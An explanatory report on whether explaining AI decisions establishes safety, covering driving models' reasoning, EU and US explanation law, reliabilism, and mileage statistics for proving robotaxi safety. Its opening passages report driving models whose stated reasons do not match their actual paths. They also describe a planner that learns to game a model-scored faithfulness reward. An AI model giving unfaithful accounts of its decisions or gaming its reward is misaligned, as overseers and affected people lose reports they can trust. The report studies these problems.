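In a further test, researchers used image-editing software to erase the object that a model had named, such as a truck, and ran the model again. They did this in 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, but the path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its reason from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but its path stayed roughly the same.

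Other studies disagree about whether Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning affects its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene, and the paths were nearly identical as long as the model had its cameras or a record of the car's recent motion. The text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5 in any configuration. But *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that in VLADriveBench, a set of driving-simulator tests, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning did shape its actions, while ORION's did not. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of manoeuvre, because the simulator tests examined whether the car planned to speed up or slow down, while Manalu and colleagues' comparison of words and paths examined left and right. ORION did poorly in both studies that included it.

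Developers are trying to train planners to give more faithful reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a planner trained on about 100,000 driving scenarios, with rewards for accurate paths, for keeping to a set format, and for faithful reasoning as scored by a second model. The second model is the weak point, because the planner learns to earn a high score whether or not the score is right. *Drive the Thoughts* instead describes checking whether the text and the path agree while the car is driving. AutoVLA's results suggest that a car could pass this check most of the time even if its stated reasons were not the real ones.

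### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over automated decisions about them. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Firms may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the result, give their own view and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

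For years lawyers disputed whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision. The EU Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her too great a risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even indicated that her credit was very good.

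The Court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. However complex the system is, the company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. A national court could accept a counterfactual, in which the company tells the customer how much the result would have changed if the data had been different.

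The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If the company described one assessment but based the refusal on another, it must explain how it reached the one it used. A fluent paragraph that a language model wrote afterwards would not meet this standard unless it matched the procedure actually used.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets, but the Court ruled out any general exemption for them. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

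A firm might try to use the word "solely" to avoid the law, either by having a person sign off on each decision or by buying scores from someone else. The Court had already narrowed the second option in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone.

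### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). When an organisation uses an AI system to make a decision about a person, that person can require the organisation to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

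Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it covers a loan officer who reads a score and then decides. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes priority where both would apply. The Court's ruling in the phone contract case concerned only the GDPR, but the consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that "meaningful" should have the same sense in both laws. BEUC also wants official guidelines that would oblige firms to explain without waiting for a request.

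Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendments of July 2026 left that date unchanged except for provisions with dates of their own. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the classification rules and main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86.

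The right may have little practical effect before December 2027. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk do not apply yet. The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank with an older, unchanged scoring system could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86, though it might still owe one under the GDPR.

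Automated driving comes under a different part of the Act. An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a product that EU product law already regulates, or a safety component of one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) cover this category. They include lane assistance in vehicles as an example of a safety component, according to datalawgy's newsletter article *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. However, the EU's vehicle-approval laws are in Section B of Annex I, and under the July 2026 regulation, the Act does not apply directly to Section B systems for most purposes. Lawmakers will instead write requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 into the vehicle laws. Article 86 is not one of those articles and covers only Annex III, so a driving system can be high-risk under the Act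 without anyone having a right under the Act to an explanation of what it did.

Annex III mentions road traffic under critical infrastructure, but only for systems that manage traffic, and Article 86 excludes the whole critical infrastructure category anyway.

Trading alone does not make an algorithm high-risk under the EU AI Act. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* lists the areas in Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, but not trading. Annex III does cover assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, according to Leaseurope's *When artificial intelligence high risk*. A broker that both lends to clients and trades for them could therefore have a high-risk system in its lending department but not on its trading desk.

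### Refusals of credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has had a specific one for credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application, or closes or worsens an existing account, must generally send an adverse-action notice. For a completed application, the deadline is 30 days. The notice must give the main reasons for the decision in specific terms or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's minimum score is not specific enough.

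The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to be faithful to its decision. They must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a main reason, even if the applicant would find it puzzling. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

It also suggests a way to find them, which is a simple kind of feature attribution. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors with the biggest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of employment and 25 for income, and that group averages 30 and 32. Length of employment comes first, with a shortfall of 20 against 7 for income. The lender may instead compare the applicant with the average of all applicants. If that average is 15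 points for length of employment and 34 for income, income comes first, with a shortfall of 9 against 5, so the choice of baseline can change the main reason, as it can with Shapley values.

### Why a lane change or a market order normally falls outside

All of these duties apply to a decision about a particular person, such as an applicant, who can use the reason, for example, to correct a mistake, contest the decision or apply again.

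| Duty | What triggers it | A lane change | A market order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision, using someone's personal data, that seriously affects them | The planner responds to the position and speed of objects | The algorithm responds to prices and volumes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision that relies on an Annex III system and has serious adverse effects on someone | Driving systems come under Annex I | Trading is not in Annex III |
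| US adverse-action notice | A lender refuses credit or makes its terms worse | Nobody has applied for credit | Nobody has applied for credit |

Of the three laws, the GDPR is the least clear on driving. A car's cameras record people's faces and number plates, which can be personal data, and being hit by a car affects someone far more than being refused a phone contract. An injured pedestrian might therefore argue that the car made an automated decision with a serious effect on them. But the GDPR's preamble describes such decisions as evaluating "personal aspects" of someone, such as their reliability or economic situation, and a planner would normally steer the same way whoever the pedestrian was. The Court has also held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest a decision. Nobody can contest a lane change before it happens, and afterwards the pedestrian needs compensation,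 which other laws cover.

The GDPR is less relevant to a market order. On most exchanges the buyer does not know who the seller is, and the algorithm would send the same order whoever was on the other side. If a pension fund gets a bad price, its savers lose money, but not because an algorithm assessed data about them.

The same companies do make some decisions that these laws can cover. A robotaxi operator's software might close a passenger's account because of a pattern in their trips, which could be serious for someone who cannot use other transport. A broker's software might refuse a client a loan for buying shares. It is less clear whether these laws cover software that automatically sells a client's shares when they are no longer worth enough to secure a loan. The client is identified and may lose a great deal, but the software may only be applying a percentage set in the contract.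 If Article 22 covers the sale, the broker could argue that automation is necessary to carry out the contract, but would still have to let the client contest the sale and ask for a person to review it.

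## Why explaining decisions does not establish that a system is safe

Lawmakers could extend the right to an explanation to every lane change and every market order. A firm would then have a reason on file for everything its system did, but it would not have shown that the system is safe. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Safety concerns all of a system's conditions of use, including rare ones that nobody has seen yet.
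2. Per-decision explanations cover only decisions that the system has already made.
3. An explanation can be unfaithful.
4. A faithful explanation can describe a dangerous rule.
5. Driving and trading systems act too fast for anyone to contest a decision before it takes effect.

Each premise faces an objection, and some of the objections are partly right.

### Conditions nobody has seen yet

Suppose a fault affects one braking decision in 100,000. An engineer who reads the explanations of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions has about a 1% chance of seeing it. In practice the sample is worse than random, because people ask for explanations of decisions that surprise them, such as braking for a plastic bag. They probably won't ask for one when a car fails to detect a pedestrian and misses him by luck.

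One objection is that no evidence covers every condition, so if explanations fail to establish safety because they are incomplete, road tests and simulations fail too. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) mentions an argument by John Symons and Jack Horner that nobody could test every path through a program within a human timescale.

Testing also covers only some conditions, and statistics limit what even very long test drives can prove. But engineers design testing programmes to support conclusions about conditions they did not test. They choose scenarios to represent the whole operational design domain (ODD) and estimate how often the system fails in each kind. Some safeguards do not depend on a sample. For example, a hard block on every order above 5,000 shares works the same way in a calm market and in a crash, as long as the block itself works. An explanation of one 200-share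 order is a much weaker basis for predicting the next order.

### Decisions already made

Engineers can run a car through simulated situations before launch and explain what it does in each one. Ward lists predicting a model's future behaviour as one use of interpretability. However, explanations from simulations cover only the situations that someone thought to simulate.

Counterfactuals cover slightly more than a single decision, because they describe what the system would have done with a different input. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on intensive-care records to predict whether a patient on a ventilator would be ready to come off it within the next hour. The network predicted that one 78-year-old woman should stay on. The researchers then looked for small changes to its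 25 inputs that would reverse the prediction. Every set of changes they found altered at least five inputs, so a single faulty reading would probably not have reversed it. But Jia and colleagues point out that one case cannot show that the network is robust.

A global explanation does cover decisions the system has not made yet. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) list what a regulator needs when deciding whether to approve a system. The list includes global explanations of the data and the model, but no explanations of single predictions.

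A global explanation of a complex model is usually a simplification. Jia and colleagues produced theirs by averaging the importance of each input over the whole dataset, and an average can hide how the network handles a rare kind of patient.

### Unfaithful explanations

The experiments with edited text showed that some driving models write out reasons that have little influence on where the car goes. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that a version of this problem affects every explanation that engineers add to a complex model afterwards. Such explanations "must be wrong", she wrote, as quoted by Jia and colleagues, because if one matched the model completely, people could use it instead of the model.

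This claim is too strong, because an incomplete explanation can still be true. A Shapley value, for example, is an exact answer to a narrow question. The premise requires only that some explanations are wrong and that the people who receive them often cannot tell which ones.

Specialists cannot always tell whether an explanation method is reliable either. Jia and colleagues contrast two evaluations of saliency maps. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, simple gradient maps and GradCAM both passed. A later study, which used satellite images, found GradCAM to be among the most reliable methods, but simple gradients did not stand out. Someone with no explanation may stay cautious, but McDermid and colleagues warn that an explanation that looks more rigorous than it is leads to unjustified trust.

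### Faithful explanations of dangerous rules

An explanation of a decision can be short, clear and faithful even when the system is dangerous. Suppose a car does not slow down for a child who has fallen off a scooter and is lying in the road. The manufacturer tells an investigator that the system measured an object less than 30 centimetres high and does not brake for objects that low. Engineers had added this rule to stop the car from braking for plastic bags.

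McDermid and colleagues distinguish descriptive explanations, which show how a model produced its output, from normative ones, which give good reasons for it. Technical methods supply only descriptive explanations. They can show that an input has a large weight in a model, but it has that weight because it helped the model produce accurate results in training. The people who chose the training data and the goals have to answer whether anyone should rely on that input. In the scooter example, the engineers who set the threshold at 30 centimetres have to justify it.

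The explanation did reveal the rule, and one faithful explanation can disprove the claim that a system is safe, though no number of harmless-looking ones can prove it. But someone has to recognise the danger in the rule. If an engineer had read the same explanation a week earlier, after the car drove over a flattened cardboard box, the rule would have seemed sensible.

### Too fast to contest

Someone refused credit has time to dispute the reasons, but a passenger in a self-driving car would need about three seconds just to read a short sentence about why it is changing lanes. In that time, at 50 km/h, the car would travel about 42 metres and the system would produce more than a hundred further outputs.

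McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations during a journey would be useful to drivers. They see a possible exception when a car asks a person to take over, because the driver has to understand the situation well enough to regain control. Unlike a driver, a doctor using the hospital network has time to look at the reasons before taking a patient off the ventilator.

The premise is weaker for trading than for driving. Nobody can review child orders that leave every few seconds, but the average parent order in Beason and Wahal's data took 84 minutes to carry out. A trader who learned within five minutes that an order came from a faulty forecast could cancel most of it. For these slower decisions, a prompt explanation can prevent some of the harm, but only if someone reads it, and a large broker may have thousands of parent orders open at once.

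### Safe or unsafe, explicable or inexplicable

A system can be safe without being explicable, and explicable without being safe. All four combinations are possible:

| | People can explain each decision | Nobody can explain each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A shuttle on a fenced site drives at 10 km/h and stops when its lidar detects anything within five metres of its path. | A neural network chooses when to buy a widely traded share, but hard limits restrict its orders to small quantities near the market price. |
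| Unsafe | An algorithm sells a fund's entire holding, at any price, whenever the share falls by 5% in a minute. | An end-to-end driving model, trained only in dry weather, drives on icy roads. |

The shuttle needs about two metres to stop, so a five-metre rule leaves a margin, and anyone can understand why it stopped. The neural network is harder to understand. If its limits allow it to buy 6,000 shares a day at no more than 1% above the market price, and a share costs €50, it can spend about €300,000 a day. Bad timing within those limits can cost the firm at most about €3,000 a day. The firm can calculate this without knowing why the network bought at 11:42.

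A 5% fall in price completely and faithfully explains every order the selling algorithm places. But if few people are buying, its own sale drives the price down further, and other funds with the same rule then sell too. Similar feedback between selling and falling prices deepened the flash crash of 2010. The driving model is also unsafe on ice, but even an investigator with all the data might not be able to explain why it braked so late.

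These examples show only that neither property guarantees the other. In practice they may often go together, because engineers find faults more easily in a program they can read. The shuttle's safety is easy to check because its rule is simple, and even the neural network is safe because of limits that everyone understands. Firms therefore have a good reason to put simple controls around models they cannot explain.

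### How two ethics frameworks treat the difference

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, part of that guidance, lists six types of explanation. A "rationale" explanation gives the reasons for a decision in plain language. A "safety and performance" explanation describes what the organisation did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust. The other four types cover responsibility, data, fairness and the system's impact.

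A bank that refuses someone a loan might give the rationale that their income was too low for the amount. In a safety and performance explanation, the bank might report that the system was right about 94% of applicants in tests, which the bank repeats every month. The applicant can use the rationale to dispute the refusal or apply for a smaller loan. The test results may reassure them about the system, or give them a different ground for complaint, but do not show why this application failed. The guidance accepts that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy in an individual case.

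The ICO uses the word "explanation" broadly enough to include a summary of safety evidence, so a firm could provide one without giving a reason for any particular decision. In its checklist, the ICO also asks organisations that use "black box" systems to consider the risks and choose suitable interpretability tools.

None of this requires a carmaker to explain a lane change. *Explaining AI in practice*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, states that the guidance is not a statutory code and that it covers decisions about individuals that use personal data. The ICO put the guidance under review after Parliament changed data protection law in June 2025, according to the same organisations' *Explaining decisions made with AI*.

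*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, sets out seven requirements for AI systems. Explaining decisions comes under "transparency". "Technical robustness and safety" is a separate requirement, which includes accuracy, reliability and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.

The guidelines accept that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, and in those cases they allow other measures, including traceability and auditability. Traceability means keeping records of the data and processes behind a decision, so that someone can reconstruct what happened. Auditability means that assessors can examine the algorithms, data and design. How much explanation a system needs depends on its context and on how serious an error would be.

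These substitutes help people hold a company to account, but they do not make its product safe. A manufacturer could keep perfect records of a car that hits pedestrians. Safety is a separate requirement in the guidelines, so the manufacturer could not meet it with good records or good explanations. However, the guidelines are voluntary and do not specify how safe a system has to be.

### The case for relying on demonstrated reliability

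Some philosophers argue that people can be justified in relying on a system that nobody can explain. Durán and Formanek developed this view for computer simulations. They call a process epistemically opaque to a person if that person cannot access and check all the steps that would justify its result. A computer may generate and discard steps too quickly for anyone to follow, and even with a full record, a person may not have time to check them all. Most computation in science is opaque, so if trust required checking each step, scientists could trust almost none of it.

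Their alternative is computational reliabilism. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which one espresso machine is reliable and another makes a good cup by luck. The first cup may taste the same from either machine, but

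*P*(next cup is good | reliable machine) > *P*(next cup is good | first cup was luck).

The drinker does not have to know how the machine works. But someone needs evidence that it is reliable, and one good cup is not enough. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Engineers check that the program solves its equations correctly, and compare the results with measurements of the real world.
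- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. One team compared two differently constructed simulations of an epidemic in Italy. If both give the same result, it is less likely to be a quirk of one model.
- **Track record.** Methods that have worked well in the past tend to survive, and engineers drop those that have failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

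The evidence must come from reliable methods. If a carmaker tests its system in a simulator, it must also show that the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, and that the street recordings used for that comparison are accurate. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked. London also warned that plausible theories about how a treatment works have often been wrong, so doctors who prefer a treatment they can explain to a better-tested one may harm patients.

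Aspirin's good record in adults did not show that it was safe for children with viral infections. For much of the twentieth century, parents gave it to children with flu. Around 1980, epidemiologists linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. Researchers found the danger by comparing outcomes, not by understanding the mechanism, so the case also supports relying on outcomes. But aspirin stays the same from year to year, while a carmaker may release new software every few weeks, after which the old record describes a slightly different product.

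Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as a reason to trust an output or protection against discrimination. They can often get these without interpretability. A regulator who suspects that a car detects dark-skinned pedestrians less reliably can compare detection rates without knowing how the network processes images. This works well when someone already suspects a fault, but less well for faults nobody has thought of.

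Scott Robbins (2019) raised a problem with demanding an explanation of every decision. He argued that people can judge whether the reasons are acceptable only if they know which considerations ought to count, and that if they know this, they could write the considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. This seems too strict, because recognising a bad reason is often much easier than listing all the good ones. Nobody can write down everything that makes a shape in the road a pedestrian, for example, but most people can see that the colour of the nearest parked car is a bad reason to think it is one.

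Reliability may also not be enough to justify using a system. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises later work on computational reliabilism, according to which good grounds for believing an output may not justify acting on it. A regulator with excellent evidence about the fleet that protects passengers but injures more cyclists would still have to decide whether to allow that fleet on the road.

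### Human drivers and the double standard

People cannot fully explain their own decisions either. A driver who brakes suddenly may say that he saw a ball roll into the road, but psychologists have long known that people often reconstruct their reasons afterwards and get them wrong. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of algorithms often apply a double standard, expecting transparency from machines that they would never expect from people. They still thought that algorithms should be explained, but with the kind of everyday reasons people give one another rather than a description of the internal mechanism.

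A British driving examiner watches a candidate for about 40 minutes and does not ask for the reason behind each turn of the wheel. If that is enough to license a person, it may seem unfair to demand more of a car that has driven millions of kilometres.

A driving examiner can rely on a lot that the test does not cover. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a yellow coat, or for one carrying a ladder. Examiners know this because candidates have human eyes and brains and have lived among other people for at least 17 years. A neural network might pass the same test but fail to recognise the person with the ladder. A software fault can also affect every car in a fleet at once, whereas a bad driver endangers the people near one car. Both differences are reasons to require more evidence about the machine, but not to require an explanation of each turn.

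### Succeeding for the right reasons

A system's good record supports a prediction only if whatever produced that record will continue to work. Sometimes a system succeeds for a reason that applies in one place but not in another. Ruling this out requires some understanding of how the system works, and critics can use this to argue against judging systems by reliability alone.

Suppose one driving system recognises pedestrians by their body shape and misses 10 in 100,000, wherever they are. Another has learned to associate pedestrians with zebra crossings, and misses 1 in 100,000 there but 10,000 in 100,000 elsewhere. In the test city, 99.95% of the pedestrians the cars meet are at zebra crossings, compared with 70% in the next town.

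| | Misses per 100,000 pedestrians in the test city | Misses per 100,000 pedestrians in the next town |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises body shape | 10 | 10 |
| Relies on zebra crossings | 6 | About 3,000 |

A regulator who saw only the totals from the test city would prefer the more dangerous system. Those totals are accurate, but more data from the same city would make the regulator more confident in the wrong conclusion.

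In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The most accurate model was a neural network. A simpler, readable model trained on the same data had associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in those hospitals, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent such patients home because of this prediction would have removed the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others they could not see. Trading firms have a comparable problem, because an algorithm that starts to trade in large quantities changes the prices it learned to predict.

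Reliabilists can accept much of this. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) holds that reliability is a tendency to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, not just a record of having done so. He discusses a 2016 study in which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the photographs.

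Durán argues that the score, however high, does not justify believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to accepted knowledge about them. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who write about the misuse of data, suggested that the network had only learned to detect smiles, because the people in the non-criminal photographs looked more cheerful.

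Durán does not think that transparency solves this problem. He argues that explaining which facial measurements produced the score would be circular, because it would use the network's own workings to justify its results. He wants outside evidence instead, including technical tests, a connection with established science, and scrutiny by other experts. But in a footnote he allows that a supporter of explanations could use them to show that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant. This concedes a lot, because technical tests had made the network look good, and knowing what it responded to would have been a quick way to find out what was wrong.

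Durán also points out that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, although some reports found its success exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Comparing its advice with the doctors' was enough to discover this, without looking inside the system.

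Engineers could find the zebra-crossing fault just as easily by testing the system on streets without zebra crossings. A reliabilist can therefore say that "succeeding for the right reasons" only means succeeding over a wider range of conditions, which better tests will establish. But streets differ in thousands of ways, and engineers cannot test every combination, so they need to know which conditions to vary. If they know that a model responds to painted stripes, they know to test it first on streets without them.

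This is a reason to seek some general understanding of the model, but less of a reason to explain every decision. A few saliency maps from a few hundred test drives might be enough to make an engineer suspicious of the stripes, and a million more from customers' journeys would add little.

### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin recommended building models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining opaque ones. A short list of rules or a points system is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent the model. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income.

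The ventilator study is a single counterexample. Jia and colleagues compared six kinds of model on the same patients, using the measure on which Wu and Zhang's network scored 0.954. The neural network in this comparison scored 0.923, while the best readable model, logistic regression, scored 0.827 and a decision tree scored 0.808. Jia and colleagues would choose a readable model if it performed about as well, but here they accepted an opaque one and used explanation methods to examine it.

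In trading, many signals are named quantities, so Rudin's advice is often practical. It is harder to follow in driving, where the inputs include millions of pixels and nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises a pedestrian. Engineers can make the planning module readable, but it still depends on a perception module that is not. A readable rule can also be a bad one, such as the rule about objects under 30 centimetres, which would fit on one line.

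### Explanation as one kind of safety evidence

In a 2021 paper, McDermid and colleagues at the University of York tried to work out where explanations belong in a safety argument. They compared two neural networks for the ventilator problem with similar accuracies, 86.5% and 87.1%, and used a feature attribution method to see which inputs mattered to each. The network with 86.5% accuracy gave almost no weight to age or gender and more to factors that doctors consider, such as how deeply the patient breathes and how the ventilator is set. The slightly more accurate network gave more weight to age and gender.

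McDermid and colleagues conclude that performance alone is not enough to judge whether a model is suitable. They add that a network that ignores gender is not necessarily less biased, because other inputs can stand in for gender. Their comparison shows that two models can reach similar results in different ways, but they did not report testing whether the more medically sensible network would do better at another hospital.

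The 2022 paper by Jia and colleagues uses explanations to support three parts of a partial safety argument for a network that predicts when to remove a patient's breathing tube. The argument's main claim is that the network's predictions are timely. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they wait too long, the patient risks complications such as pneumonia.

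Jia and colleagues were unsure whether their training data should include patients who had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal, so they trained one network with these patients and one without. They then picked a case on which the two networks disagreed. The patient should have stayed on the ventilator, but the network trained with the failed removals predicted that the patient was ready to come off it. The researchers calculated which training cases had influenced this error. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were failed removals, and more of the failed removals had a harmful influence than a helpful one, so they chose the network trained without them. Explaining a single decision helped to improve the whole system here, but one case is weak evidence for a choice that affects every patient.

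Another part is whether the network uses medically sensible information. Its three most important inputs were how sedated the patient was, how much oxygen the ventilator supplied, and which mode the ventilator was in. Doctors agreed that these matter, and the medical literature supports this. The remaining part is robustness. The evidence for it is the patient for whom at least five inputs had to change to alter the network's output. Jia and colleagues mark this part as unfinished.

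The rest of the argument needs other evidence. Test results have to show how often the network is right, and ordinary software checks have to show that the program runs correctly. Jia and colleagues see no role for explanations in those software checks. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety", and that hospitals would often need clinical trials as well. McDermid and colleagues expect explanations to become more important, because they doubt that machine learning will ever be tested as rigorously as conventional software.

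The York method works best when experts can recognise a sensible reason. Doctors can judge a ranking of 25 named inputs, and a trading firm could review momentum, volatility and its other signals in much the same way. Camera images are harder to review because, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, the bright areas on a saliency map may not correspond to any concept people use. To find out whether a car is responding to the stripes of a zebra crossing or to the person standing on them, an engineer has to erase the stripes from the image or test the car on a street without them.

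## What driving records can prove

A driving system's record on public roads is the most direct evidence of how safe it is. How much the record can prove depends on how often the harm happens. Minor crashes are common, so even a small fleet can gather useful figures within months. Deaths are so rare that Waymo, after more than 270 million driverless miles, still considers its record too short to compare its death rate with that of human drivers.

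### How many miles a demonstration needs

Suppose that deaths occur independently of one another, at an average rate of *R* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then e^(−*Rn*). To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *R*, a fleet has to drive so far without a death that a system with rate *R* would have had only a 1 − *C* chance of doing the same:

e^(−*Rn*) = 1 − *C*, which gives *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

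For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.00, so the distance is three divided by the rate that the fleet wants to rule out.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (440 million kilometres) without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

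That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect run. A real fleet will eventually have deaths, and to show that it has fewer than human drivers, it needs enough of them to estimate a rate. If *H* is the human rate and *λ* the fleet's true rate, the distance is

*n* = *λ* × [ (1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*) ]²

The two numbers in the brackets correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The formula squares the gap between the rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the miles needed. If the fleet's death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, the test needs about 11 billion miles. If the rate is 5% lower, the test needs 215 billion, which would take the same hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

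More frequent events need far fewer miles, as Kalra and Paddock's other results show:

| Miles needed to show that | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016), a reply on an engineers' mailing list, safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from killing anyone, and that a hundred cars could drive the necessary million miles or so in a year. This works if the system's crashes are fatal about as often as people's are. But seat belts and airbags don't protect people outside the car. A system that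 avoided nearly every minor collision but sometimes failed to see pedestrians at night could have a very high death rate despite a very low crash rate.

The formula also extends to fleets that have had deaths. With one death, the upper limit on the expected number is the value of *m* that solves e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) = 0.05, which is 4.74. With two deaths it is 6.30. Dividing by the miles driven gives the highest death rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence. For a fleet with 270 million miles, the results are:

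| Deaths so far | Upper limit on expected deaths | Upper limit on the rate, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 1.11 |
| One | 4.74 | 1.76 |
| Two | 6.30 | 2.33 |

Even with no deaths, this fleet would narrowly fail to show that its rate is below 1.09. With one death it would need about 435 million miles in total, and with two about 580 million. The human rate also changes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022, and a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. The fleet could show that its rate is below the 2022 figure if it had no deaths, but not if it had one.

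### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes both its crashes and its driverless miles, which totalled 271.3 million through June 2026. They come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The main results on Waymo's safety data page are:

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
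| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 1,020 over the same number of miles. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of traffic in the counties it serves. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense city centres. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of them go unreported to police.

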